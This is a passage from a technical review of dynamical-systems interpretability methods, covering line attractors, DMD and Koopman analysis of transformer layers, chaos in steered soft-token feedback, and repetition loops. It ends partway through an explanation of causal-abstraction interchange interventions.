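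This arrangement is called a line attractor. The state returns within a few steps if pushed off the line, but stays where it lands if pushed along it. The slowest mode at each point had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of what was added at the start, while the next two each keep about 17%. The network can therefore use its position on the line as a running total.

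The linear account also shows what each word adds. Since the top eigenvalue is close to 1, the lasting effect of a word x is

r₁(ℓ₁·Bx)

where r₁ is the top eigenvector and ℓ₁ is the matching left eigenvector, which measures how much of a change enters the slow mode. The number ℓ₁·Bx was positive for words like "great", negative for words like "bad" and near zero for neutral words, and r₁ pointed along the line. So the network mostly counts positive and negative words. As in the "cat" and "happy" example, the vector that reads the information differs from the one that stores it.

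The account passed several tests. When the network received no input, states sampled at random from the test reviews settled near a slow point within a few steps. Given the true previous state, the linear approximation at the nearest slow point predicted the next state to within about 10%. But when Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the approximation for many steps, its errors accumulated and it classified reviews much worse than the LSTM.

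A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear dynamics are powerful enough for it. On IMDB film reviews, a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5%, better than all four recurrent networks. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, against 95.1% for the LSTM, so something beyond counting words helps there. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that the network may also handle phrases like "not bad", which their account doesn't cover.

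The dynamical analysis thus supported a linear direction and explained why information along it lasts. A stronger causal test would be to push the state along the line halfway through a review and check whether the output shifts by the predicted amount.

### Switching between linear models

When a network has several slow points, someone has to decide which linear approximation applies to the current state. A switching linear model makes this choice part of the model:

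hₜ = A_z hₜ₋₁ + V_z xₜ + b_z + noise

The regime z determines the matrices A_z and V_z and the constant b_z. In some versions, the regime depends on the current state.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, replaced the fixed list of regimes with a small second network. This network takes the current state and outputs a nearby slow point, and the Jacobians at that point give the next linear step. They trained the recurrent network and its linear approximation together, so that both solved the task, their states agreed and the output points were nearly fixed.

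One task was to remember the last nonzero value on each of three input channels, which requires eight memory states. The switching model simulated whole trials with much less error than the standard method, even though the standard method received the true previous state at every step. However, the joint training also rearranged the recurrent network's slow points, even when it began from the weights of a network that had already been trained normally.

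The account therefore describes a network trained to be easy to approximate, which may differ from the one the researcher wanted to explain. In a second task, though, where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals depending on context, the solution hardly changed. To explain an existing model, a researcher would have to freeze its weights and train only the switching part, which might make the approximation worse.

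### Attractors of an autoencoder

The same analysis works for any map from a space to itself. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, built such a map from an autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D. Decoding a short code z and encoding the result gives a new code,

f(z) = E(D(z))

and repeating this produces a trajectory. The arrows f(z) − z form what they call a latent vector field. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of f there has size below 1. If f shrank all distances by at least some fixed proportion, it would have only one fixed point, so two attractors are possible only if f fails to shrink distances somewhere.

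Fumero and colleagues trained 30 image autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors decoded to near copies of training images, and the autoencoders reconstructed new images poorly. Reconstruction improved with longer codes, and the attractors resembled individual training images less. Attractors can therefore show what an autoencoder has memorised.

They also used trajectories to detect unfamiliar images in an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, scoring each image by the average distance from its trajectory to the nearest attractor of the training images. The AUROC was 91 to 93 on four datasets, compared with 32 to 89 for a nearest-neighbour baseline. The baseline was weak because it averaged distances over 2,000 neighbours. It did worse than chance on two datasets, where reversing its score would have raised its AUROC from 43 to 57 and from 32 to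 68. A baseline that used a handful of neighbours, or only the starting point's distance to the attractors, would better test whether the trajectory helps.

An autoencoder normally encodes and decodes each input once. Its attractors summarise what the weights contain, but they arise from repeatedly feeding its output back in as input. If a researcher trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations, the attractors would primarily describe the autoencoder rather than the language model.

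### What changes in a transformer

A transformer's layers have different weights, so a model with one matrix for all layers averages over different computations. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) instead fits a separate matrix to every layer, to warn of unstable training. Separate matrices make it possible to compare layers, but an eigenvalue of one layer's matrix no longer describes what happens over many layers.

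The layers also provide few steps for fitting a model. After 32 layers, a difference shrinks to 72% of its original size if the eigenvalue is 0.99, and to 97% if it is 0.999. The sentiment network's slow mode, with an eigenvalue of about 0.999, would be hard to distinguish from perfect memory in so few steps.

Finally, attention makes the next state at one position depend on other positions. For 100 tokens in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the full state has 409,600 numbers. A model of the last token alone leaves out all but 4,096 of them, so it can't distinguish two prompts that have the same last-token state at one layer but different last-token states at the next.

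### Flow through the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated the last token's residual stream as a trajectory over layers. They recorded it in Llama 3.1 8B before every attention and feed-forward block, which gives 64 states per text. The state changed more per step in later layers, most clearly in the last third of the network.

They also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change over depth. The curves made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They liken these curves to unstable periodic orbits. But any smooth sequence that goes up and down makes clockwise loops in such a plot, because the value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative. If the shuffle kept each value paired with its original rate of change, the values would no longer rise and fall with those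 rates, and the loops would disappear for any such sequence. Shuffling the values first and then recomputing the rates would be a better control.

The perturbation test is more informative. Using one prompt, Fernando and Guitchounts summarised the states by two principal components and replaced the state at a given layer with points on a grid in that plane. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states returned close to the original path. After replacements at layers 0 and 31, they often ended up far from it. These results place the attractor-like behaviour in the middle layers, although the paper's abstract places it in the lower layers.

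Layer 31 is the last of the 32 layers, so there is almost no time to recover, which would explain the failure there. Recovery in the middle layers doesn't require an attractor, because attention could copy the lost information back from earlier tokens if they kept their original states. The replacement also discarded everything outside the two-dimensional plane, a much more drastic change than adding a steering vector. Repeating the test with steering vectors, and measuring whether the next-token predictions recover, would be more useful for interpretability.

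### Vision transformers with reused blocks

Layers with different weights can carry out similar computations. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An additional token, cls, collects information about the whole image. The layers formed a few contiguous groups with similar activations within each group, but layers can have similar activations without doing the same thing.

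Raptor is a replacement network for DINOv2 ViT-B, a widely used image model. It has one trained block per group of layers. Each block runs as many times as its group has layers, and is trained to reproduce the original activations at every layer. ViT-S is a smaller version of ViT-B. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
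|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks recover 96% of the original's classification accuracy. The approximation is weaker on tasks that need detail about every patch, where even four blocks score slightly below ViT-S.

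Jacobs and colleagues also found that swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, while using a layer from another group made the model collapse. This is good evidence that the groups differ in function as well as in appearance.

The evidence that training creates this repetition is weaker. Raptor reproduced untrained networks better than trained ones, perhaps because the layers of an untrained network change the state in simpler ways. The best Raptor also receives a learned vector for the layer number, so it doesn't apply exactly the same map each time. Adding that vector raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

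Because activations grow longer with depth, Jacobs and colleagues looked for attractors among directions instead of states. They rescaled every state to length 1 and computed its cosine with the final direction. The cosine rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 1. Images from five classes ended in separate compact regions, which Jacobs and colleagues call angular attractors.

However, the cosine has to equal 1 at the last layer, and the growth in length alone could make directions appear to settle. Perturbations provide a better test, and the average perturbed path bent back towards the original.

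A second measurement is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two contradictory ways. The final effect on patch tokens is said to fall when the push comes at a deeper layer, and also to fall when more layers remain after the push. Only the second pattern would show that the layers absorb the push. For the cls token, late pushes had larger effects.

### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method from fluid mechanics, fits one matrix to many transitions. The researcher puts the observed states side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the state that follows each one in the matching column of X′. The aim is to find a matrix A with

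X′ ≈ AX

by minimising ‖X′ − AX‖². Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives (X′ − AX)Xᵀ = 0, so A = X′Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. When XXᵀ has no inverse, A = X′X⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse.

The eigenvalues of A are growth factors per step. An eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks a difference to about 35% of its original size after ten steps, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, while an eigenvalue of 1.2 multiplies it by about 6.2. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add a rotation. A pair of size 0.9 with an angle of 36° returns a difference to its original direction after ten steps, at about 35% of its original size.

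For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, A has 16.8 million entries, but one text passing through 32 layers provides only 32 transitions, so many different matrices would fit perfectly. Researchers therefore keep only the r directions in which the states vary most and fit an r × r matrix. Even so, *ReLaX* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, warns that DMD often produces spurious eigenvalues in complex systems. Unlike a Jacobian, A describes how naturally occurring states change on average, so it may be badly wrong about a steering vector that points in a direction that is rare among natural states.

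### Why one matrix cannot have two attracting points

Suppose a linear model with a constant, h → Ah + c, has two fixed points p and q. Subtracting the two equations p = Ap + c and q = Aq + c gives

A(p − q) = p − q

so A has an eigenvalue of 1 along the line between them. Every point on that line is then fixed as well. Neither p nor q is isolated, and neither attracts its neighbours on the line. A linear model can have one attracting point or a line attractor, but it can't have two separate attracting points.

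The tanh map has stable fixed points at 0.995 and −0.995, which this argument rules out for a linear model. Fitting h′ = ah to the five transitions that start from 0.01 gives a = 1.63. This model explains 94% of the squared size of the next states but predicts poorly over several layers. Starting from 0.01, it predicts 0.115 after five layers, where the true value is 0.962, and about 175 after twenty layers, where the true state has settled at 0.995.

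### Lifted coordinates and more regimes

Koopman methods keep the model linear but apply it to chosen functions of the state, called observables. The Koopman operator K turns an observable g into its value one step later:

(Kg)(h) = g(F(h))

K is linear even when F is not, because adding two observables and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step for each and then adding. The space of all observables is infinite-dimensional, so researchers choose a finite list ψ(h) and fit ψ(F(h)) ≈ Kψ(h). Ordinary DMD is the special case where the observables are the coordinates of h. *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2024) applied this idea to neural network layers.

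For the tanh map, one extra observable is enough to represent both attracting points. Let s be the sign of h, which never changes. Near the attractors, where the slope is about 0.03,

h′ = 0.03h + 0.965s, s′ = s

is an accurate model, and it is linear in h and s together. Its fixed points still form a line in the (h, s) plane, as the argument requires, but s can only be 1 or −1, so only two of them can occur. Starting from 0.01, the model predicts 0.965 after one layer, although the true value is 0.030. It gets the destination right and the route wrong.

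Choosing the sign required knowing where the boundary was. When researchers don't know this, they try large collections of functions, such as products of coordinates. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million pairwise products, far too many to fit reliably with any realistic number of training texts, so the operator may fit accidental patterns in those texts. Standard Koopman theory also requires the space to be the same before and after a step. *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* (2026) drops that requirement, so a similar analysis can cover maps from prompts to responses.

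A switching model handles the tanh map more directly. It can use h′ = 3h when h lies between about −0.33 and 0.33, the constant 0.995 above that range, and −0.995 below it. Starting from 0.01, it predicts 0.03, 0.09, 0.27, 0.81 and 0.995, while the true values are 0.030, 0.090, 0.263, 0.658 and 0.962. The model captures both the growth near zero and the two values where h settles.

Switching models overfit when they have too many regimes. Ten regimes with 100 × 100 matrices have 100,000 entries to fit, plus the rule that chooses between regimes. With enough regimes, each one can end up fitting only a few training texts. Researchers should choose the number of regimes by how well the model predicts held-out texts, and check that the same boundaries appear when they refit it on different samples.

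### Results on language models

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted DMD over the layers of seven Qwen and Llama models. They used 100 questions from each of 57 school and university subjects, with one rank-100 operator per subject for all layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, they tested how well different methods predicted the next layer's state from the true previous state, for five subjects:

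| Method | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| DMD | 0.190 |
| Copy the previous state | 0.245 |
| Best nonlinear kernel | 0.64 |

DMD's error was about 22% lower than that of simple copying, a much smaller improvement than the reported 99% variance explained in the middle layers suggests. Variance explained here is 1 minus the squared error, so copying with an error of 0.245 would already score 94%. DMD fit poorly at both ends of the network, explaining about 0% of the variance at the first layer and 73% at the last.

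Kayal and Dashti take the kernel's failure as a reason to prefer a linear operator. The kernel implicitly adds many nonlinear observables, but all ten settings they tried did worse than copying the previous state. A useful set of observables should at least be able to copy that state, so the result suggests this kernel was unsuitable, but it isn't good evidence against lifting in general.

They then compared subjects by the subspaces of their 50 strongest DMD modes. A subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. This result could simply reflect which words and concepts appear in the questions. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test the obvious static baselines, such as each subject's mean activation or main principal components. They also did not intervene on the modes.

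*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) applies DMD over input tokens at one layer to find the words that most influence a classification. It scores each word by how strongly the change in activation at that word aligns with the leading modes. The paper compares these rankings with reference lists from GPT-4.1 for three models and three datasets.

DMD found more of the listed words than principal component analysis (PCA) in most cases, but its average advantage was only about 3 percentage points. The reported results also use the best of four DMD variants in each setting, which favours DMD. In a direct test, masking the words DMD ranked highest reduced accuracy the most in 2 of 9 settings and the least in 4. These results are weak evidence that modelling the order of tokens helps. The basic DMD model also omits the next word, a new input that strongly affects the next state. The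 recurrent analysis included this input through Bxₜ.

Other work fits switching models to chains of thought, with one step per sentence. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the errors of a single linear fit clustered around several sizes, which suggests more than one regime. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) proposes hidden regimes that persist over several sentences and govern how activations change. The clusters might also correspond to visible differences, such as long calculations and short restatements. The regimes would be more convincing if they predicted the next activation better than the sentence's length and type do. (These trajectories also involve generated text feeding back into the model.)

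### Good one-step predictions can fail near a boundary

Most of these studies give the model the true state before every prediction. A real forecast has to use its own previous predictions, so later layers act on its errors:

eₖ₊₁ ≈ Jeₖ + εₖ

Here eₖ is the accumulated error, εₖ is the new error at layer k, and J is the layer's Jacobian. If the layers neither amplified nor shrank errors, independent errors of 10% per layer would add up to about 55% over 30 layers. In a sensitive region, the total can be much larger.

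Suppose the switching model of the tanh map mistakenly uses h′ = 3h − 0.04 in its middle regime. Its one-step error there is only 0.04. But starting from 0.01, it predicts −0.01, −0.07, −0.25, −0.79 and −0.995, ending at the wrong attractor, because the mistake moves the boundary from 0 to 0.02 and the starting value lies between the two. Starting from 0.50, the same mistake has almost no effect on the result. If most test texts start far from a boundary, the average error will be small even though the model fails on inputs near the boundary, which are the ones a dynamical account was meant to explain.

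In the Raptor experiments, which used a real network, the three-block version had an ImageNet accuracy of 3.9% when Jacobs and colleagues trained it only to predict each layer from the true previous layer. Training it on its own predictions as well raised the accuracy to 72.7%.

Researchers should start the fitted model and the network from the same state, run both to the last layer, and compare their outputs as well as their activations. The test set should include pairs of states on opposite sides of a known boundary, and states moved by the steering vector being studied. A linear regression that predicts the last layer directly from the starting layer is a useful comparison because it doesn't accumulate errors from layer to layer. If the dynamical model is no better than this regression at predicting which pushes move a state across the boundary, its attractors add little to the explanation.

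## Analysing feedback during text generation

A dynamical model fitted to the layers covers a single forward pass. To generate text, a language model runs all its layers once per token and adds each chosen token to its own input:

yₙ₊₁ drawn from softmax(z(sₙ)/T), sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

Here sₙ is the text so far, z(sₙ) holds the logits for the next token, and T is the sampling temperature. The trajectory now runs over generated tokens and can last for thousands of steps instead of 32, so a difference that one pass barely changes has many more chances to grow.

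Tokens are discrete, however, so a small perturbation may not change which token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so if the leading token is 0.5 logits ahead, narrowing the gap by 0.01 doesn't change the choice. The perturbation stays in the stored activations that later tokens attend to, and it may change a later choice where the gap is smaller. The context also grows with every token, so the full state never repeats, and a "loop" in generated text is only a repeating pattern in the recent tokens.

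### What to hold fixed

Two runs can produce different texts even if neither amplifies small differences. With sampling, different random seeds can produce different tokens from identical probabilities. A different temperature or repetition penalty changes the probabilities themselves. Both runs therefore need the same seed and decoding rule.

They also need the same numerical precision and batch layout, which is the set of requests that a GPU processes together. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, and GPUs add in different orders for different matrix shapes. A prompt can therefore get slightly different logits when it runs with three other prompts than when it runs alone.

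A simple control is to run the unperturbed prompt twice and check that the runs are identical. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found that repeated runs were identical to the last bit in all 448 settings tested, as long as the matrix shapes stayed the same. Once a setup passes this control, any difference must come from whatever the researcher changed. Showing sensitive dependence also requires evidence that the difference grew, because a tiny, constant difference can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied.

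### The soft-token map

Jones removed both the discrete tokens and the growing context. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x. Instead of choosing a token, it returns the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and this "soft token" replaces x at the next step:

F(x) = Eᵀp, with p = softmax(z(x)/T)

The rows of E are the token embeddings. Soft Thinking, a recent inference method, feeds back similar averages, but its context grows as it runs. Jones's version applies the same map at every step and can run for any number of steps, so attractors and Lyapunov exponents have their ordinary meaning, as in a recurrent network.

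The Jacobian follows from the chain rule. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model that Jones studied most closely, uses E for its output layer too, so z = Eh, where h is the final hidden state. The derivative of p with respect to z is (diag(p) − ppᵀ)/T. If J is the Jacobian of h with respect to x, then

DF = Eᵀ · (diag(p) − ppᵀ)/T · E · J = (1/T) Σₚ J

The matrix Σₚ = Eᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)E is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's next-token probabilities. It is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings. In models with a separate output matrix, a cross-covariance between input and output vectors replaces it.

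With only two possible tokens, Σₚ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the first. If that token's logit is 2 higher than the other's, p(1 − p)/T is 0.001 at T = 0.25, 0.105 at T = 1 and 0.059 at T = 4. At low temperature one token has nearly all the probability, so a small change in the logits has almost no effect. At high temperature the division by T weakens the response. If the two logits are equal, however, the value is 1/(4T), which keeps rising as T falls.

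Jones proved that at a high enough temperature every starting vector converges to the same fixed point. As the temperature approaches zero, the map approaches greedy decoding with a one-token memory, which must eventually repeat because it has finitely many possible outputs. In four sweeps without steering, chaos appeared only between temperatures of about 0.63 and 1.9.

The steering vector αv does not depend on x, so it affects the Jacobian only by changing p and J. Jones's main vector was the mean difference between eight philosophical and eight neutral sentences at layer 12, scaled so that α = 0.07 adds a vector 7% as long as a typical activation. The readout (the softmax and the averaging of embeddings) amplified differences about 13 times more per step in chaotic runs than in nearly unsteered runs at the same temperature. The rest of the network amplified them about equally in both.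 In this model, then, steering causes chaos mainly by making several next tokens similarly likely. In Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated readout effect was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero.

### Periodic loops, chaos and advance forecasts

Jones called a setting chaotic if its largest exponent exceeded 0.001 per step and it showed no period of up to 32 steps. In one closely studied range of temperatures and steering strengths, 30% of settings met both criteria. Some of these were long transients, since 49 of 192 sampled settings fell into a periodic loop within 100,000 steps.

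At α = 0.0642 and T = 0.70, the standard starting vector leads to a three-step loop whose most probable tokens are a blank line, "The" and "existence". A different starting vector leads to a two-step loop, "is it". At α = 0.0652, the second vector still leads to "is it", but the standard one now leads to output that alternates irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". For another pair of settings, Jones used interval arithmetic, which tracks strict bounds on every rounding error, to prove that attracting loops of periods two and three coexist.

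The switch between regimes can be predicted from the network's derivatives. At T = 0.77, the "is it" loop is stable until α reaches about 0.0628, where it merges with an unstable loop and both disappear. This event is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Just beyond it, the state still moves very slowly through the place where the loop used to be. If u is the position along the critical direction and ε is the distance of α past the fold, two steps of the map give approximately

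u′ = u + aε + bu²

Jones computed a ≈ −4.83 and b ≈ −25.4 from the network's first and second derivatives, without fitting them to any trajectory. Each application of the equation changes u by aε + bu², which is never zero when ε is positive but is tiny near u = 0. Crossing a long channel takes about π/√(abε) applications, so reducing the distance ε from the fold to a quarter doubles the number needed. In the channel that Jones tested, crossing took 71 applications at ε = 0.00001 and 14 at ε = 0.0001, both as predicted.

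The prospective test used four other folds, and every forecast was fixed before the corresponding trajectories ran. The continuous version of the equation predicted 42 of 48 measured passage times to within one iterate, including all 24 in the first stage and 18 of 24 in the second. All six misses were on one period-six loop, where the measured times were 3–5% shorter than forecast. The total slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Jones made the continuous version the main forecast only after the first stage. The original main forecast, which iterates the equation step by step, was within one iterate in 39 cases. Seven of the first-stage forecasts were also easy to get right because they were for five iterates or fewer. However, the method also predicted 154.7 iterates for a passage that took 155.

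These trajectories began at chosen points in the channel. When the loop ran freely and entered the channel on its own, the median forecast error was 4–8%, but individual forecasts were off by up to 71%. The local equation describes the slow passage well but doesn't predict where the state will enter the channel.

Other transitions also matched the theory of simple maps. As the steering strength changes, the three-step loop doubles its period repeatedly, to 6, 12, 24 and so on. The ratio of successive intervals between doublings reached 4.6688, close to the theoretical limit of 4.6692. In the later doublings only one direction mattered, because perturbations in every other direction shrank to the level of rounding error within one cycle. The derivatives around the loop determine this direction, which need not resemble the steering vector.

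Chaos also occurs in much larger models. The size sweep covered fifteen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families plus one mixture-of-experts model. Eleven of the fourteen dense models were chaotic at some temperatures without steering. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic in 20.8% of a scanned region, but Qwen2.5-72B was chaotic at only six of 1,024 settings.

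Printed text can look periodic even when the underlying dynamics are not. In one run, the same seven most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps, but their probabilities never repeated and the exponent stayed at 0.091 per step.

### Batch layout and reproducibility

Jones tested whether the regime affects reproducibility by running 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit precision, changing only the batch layout. In the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs diverged at about the step expected from their Lyapunov exponents. In three larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the two runs diverged for all 68 chaotic loops but only 1 of 68 periodic loops.

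This contrast depends on high precision. In BF16, which many deployed models use, the runs separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including periodic ones, so the regime predicts reproducibility poorly in that format.

Batch layout also affects answers, but more narrowly. With Soft Thinking in Qwen2.5-7B, reducing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21% of answers to 256 school-level word problems, compared with 2.3% for ordinary greedy reasoning. Continuous feedback may not be the cause, because feeding back only the most probable token in the same pipeline changed 17.6%. Many answers from three stronger reasoning models also changed, but almost all were on problems where the model had hit a token limit. When the model finished within the limits in both layouts, the layout changed 3 of 480 answers with soft thinking and none of 477 with sampled thinking.

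### Limits to transfer

The growing context and discrete tokens of ordinary generation both matter. The "is it" loop depends on a soft token that mixes "it" with "there". The loop did not exist at any steering strength tested when the model chose tokens greedily. Replacing the exact average with an average of eight sampled embeddings shortened the mean slow passage near the fold from 120 steps to 7.8. The fold analysis therefore doesn't apply directly to sampled text.

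Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four-fifths of the temperatures tested when it read its last 8 or 16 soft tokens, up from a third when it read only one. In the smallest model, every fixed prompt that Jones tried produced chaos at some settings. But of the settings that were chaotic for either a given prompt or the original one, only 1–37% were chaotic for both, so a map of regimes for one prompt is a poor guide to another. The detailed work on folds, period doubling and proofs comes almost entirely from the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

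Two other studies kept the discrete tokens and the growing context. Their designs differ from Jones's in several ways:

| | Jones | *Chaos in reason* | Farid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed back | Average embedding | Most probable token | Most probable or sampled token |
| Context | Fixed prompt and one vector | Growing | Growing |
| Main models | Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M |
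| What varies | Temperature, steering strength | Prompt embeddings | Temperature |
| Main measurement | Exponents, periods, passage times | Tokens until texts first differ | Probability of leaving a loop |

### Chaos in chain-of-thought reasoning

*Chaos in reason* added random perturbations of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings and let the model write out its reasoning. In about 90% of pairs of runs, the two runs chose identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. The distance jumped when they first chose different tokens. This growth was too abrupt for exponential curves to fit well, so the paper could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent. It still interprets the jumps, recurring patterns and low estimated dimension as signatures of chaos.

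The jumps are good evidence that tiny changes can alter the text, but they are weak evidence of exponential growth, because any two different texts will soon have different hidden states, whatever made the first token differ. The time before the first differing token could show whether the perturbation grows. If it stays at a constant size δ, it changes a token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. The chance of this per token is proportional to δ, so a perturbation ten times smaller should take about ten times as long to change the text. If the perturbation grows exponentially at rate λ per token, making it ten times smaller should delay the change by only about 2.3/λ tokens.

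That test needs higher precision than the FP16 used here. The experimenters estimated that FP16 rounding limits the precision of activations to about 0.0005, and they perturbed the embeddings by less than that. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but rounding may have contributed to some of the divergences.

They also restricted how far back each token could attend. The texts never diverged with a window of one token. They diverged almost immediately with very short windows, not at all with intermediate ones, and after a delay with long ones. In the intermediate case, the perturbed prompt apparently dropped out of the window before it could change a token. This supports their view that attention carries the perturbation forward, though attention is the only part of a transformer that could do so within a pass. With sampling at T = 0.6, the low-dimensional pattern in the last layer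 broke down. The trajectory results all come from one distilled model.

### Escape from repetition loops

Farid asked how sampled text gets out of a loop once it has begun to repeat itself. Farid continued 40 short prompts greedily for 320 tokens, and 37 ended in a loop in each of the two models. As long as the loop continues, the context is known in advance, so the logits stored during this run give the exact probability of staying in the loop at any temperature. At step i of the loop, that probability is

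pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δ/T))

where the sum runs over all other tokens and Δ is how far each one's logit trails the repeating token's. At low temperature, the chance of leaving during one cycle is roughly exp(−Δ_min/T), multiplied by the number of tokens tied for the smallest gap Δ_min. The rate at which a particle escapes from an energy well has the same form, with the logit gap as the height of the barrier.

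This formula follows from the softmax, so its close fit to the data (a correlation of 0.997) mainly confirms the calculation. The main finding is that the barrier grows as the cycle repeats, so each repetition makes the next one more likely. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With a single competing token and T = 0.5, these gaps give escape chances of about 33%, 0.9% and 0.07% at the weakest step of the cycle.

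The gap usually levelled off, so the loops are not permanent at any positive temperature. How long the text stays in a loop depends on the temperature and the length of the generation. For GPT-2, the temperature at which the loops' survival probability was one half fell from 0.67 for a single cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. Larger Pythia models had deeper loops. The corresponding temperature for 16 cycles rose from 0.43 in the model with 70 million parameters to 0.64 in the one with 1 billion.

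When Farid raised the temperature only after detecting a loop, the share of generations that ended in exact loops fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive, with the repeated text still in the context. At a constant temperature of 0.8, 82% of GPT-2's texts passed automatic checks for repetition and incoherence, and none of Farid's controllers did better.

Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, never entered an exact loop on 18 mathematics problems, but at T = 0.2 it kept rechecking the same step in new words, and 13 of its 18 attempts ran out of tokens. It reached the right answer in 28% of attempts at T = 0.2, 61% at 0.6 and 22% at 1.0. With so few problems, the difference between the first two could be due to chance. Farid did not measure a Lyapunov exponent for generation and lists doing so as an open problem.

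### What a steering direction leaves out

A steering vector specifies which way to push but not the strength at which the behaviour will switch. In Jones's model, the "is it" loop exists on only one side of α = 0.0628, although the vector is the same on both sides. Where two loops coexist, the outcome depends on the starting state as well as the vector, strength and temperature. Jones recommends mapping these boundaries before choosing a steering strength in systems with continuous feedback. No one has yet tested whether ordinary generation has comparable boundaries.

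Analysing the feedback can also prevent us from wrongly attributing the chaos that the philosophy vector produces to its philosophical content. A vector's direction affects which words appear, but it doesn't have to be meaningful to produce chaos. In one scan, the philosophy vector made 6.8% of settings chaotic, while three random vectors of the same length made 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% chaotic.

Single steps can overstate growth here, just as single layers do. Along one eight-step loop, every step stretched some perturbation by a factor of 1.2 to 21, yet all perturbations shrank over the full cycle. In chaotic loops, even a perfect account of one forward pass allows prediction only a short way ahead. At the largest exponents Jones measured in unsteered models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, a difference of one millionth grows to full size in 15 to 50 steps.

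This analysis does not explain what the computation means. The numbers a and b predict how long the state lingers near a vanished loop, but not why the network ranks "it" and "there" so highly after "is". The same equation describes folds in systems that have nothing to do with language. Even when Jones replaced the whole prompt with one random vector, 8–10% of settings were chaotic, so chaos is weak evidence of what the model is processing. It is also a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. In ordinary sampling, accuracy on multiplication problems was 7.1 points lower for prompts with chaotic loops, but the gap disappeared after Jones controlled for difficulty.

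Linear methods could help explain the switch at a fold. Near the fold, the critical direction is the change in the soft token that dies out most slowly. A researcher could trace that change to the residual stream at a middle layer, check whether it matches a known probe or sparse-autoencoder feature, and remove the feature to see whether the fold moves. A match would connect the switch to a concept, and removing the feature would show whether the concept helps to cause the switch.

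## Judging an alternative against a linear baseline

A flexible method will usually fit a network's activations better than a linear one, even if the network does nothing like what the method describes, because the method can perform part of the computation itself. This is the main risk in preferring regions, curves, path classifiers or dynamical models to a single direction, since they all have more freedom. Testing a method with interventions helps, but a flexible enough method can pass those tests too.

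### How an alignment map works

Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and matches each variable to part of the network's state. If the match is right, changing a variable should affect the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching part of the state affects the network's output.

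In one task, a model must complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". One possible algorithm records in a single variable v whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to v. To test the match, the researcher carries out an interchange intervention:

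1. Run the network on the base sentence above and on a source sentence where the first person is the giver, such as "Tom and Ana found a coin. Tom gave it to".
2. Apply φ to both activations at the chosen layer.
3. Copy the coordinates assigned to v from the source to the base.
4. Apply φ⁻¹, put the result back into the base run and compute the remaining layers.

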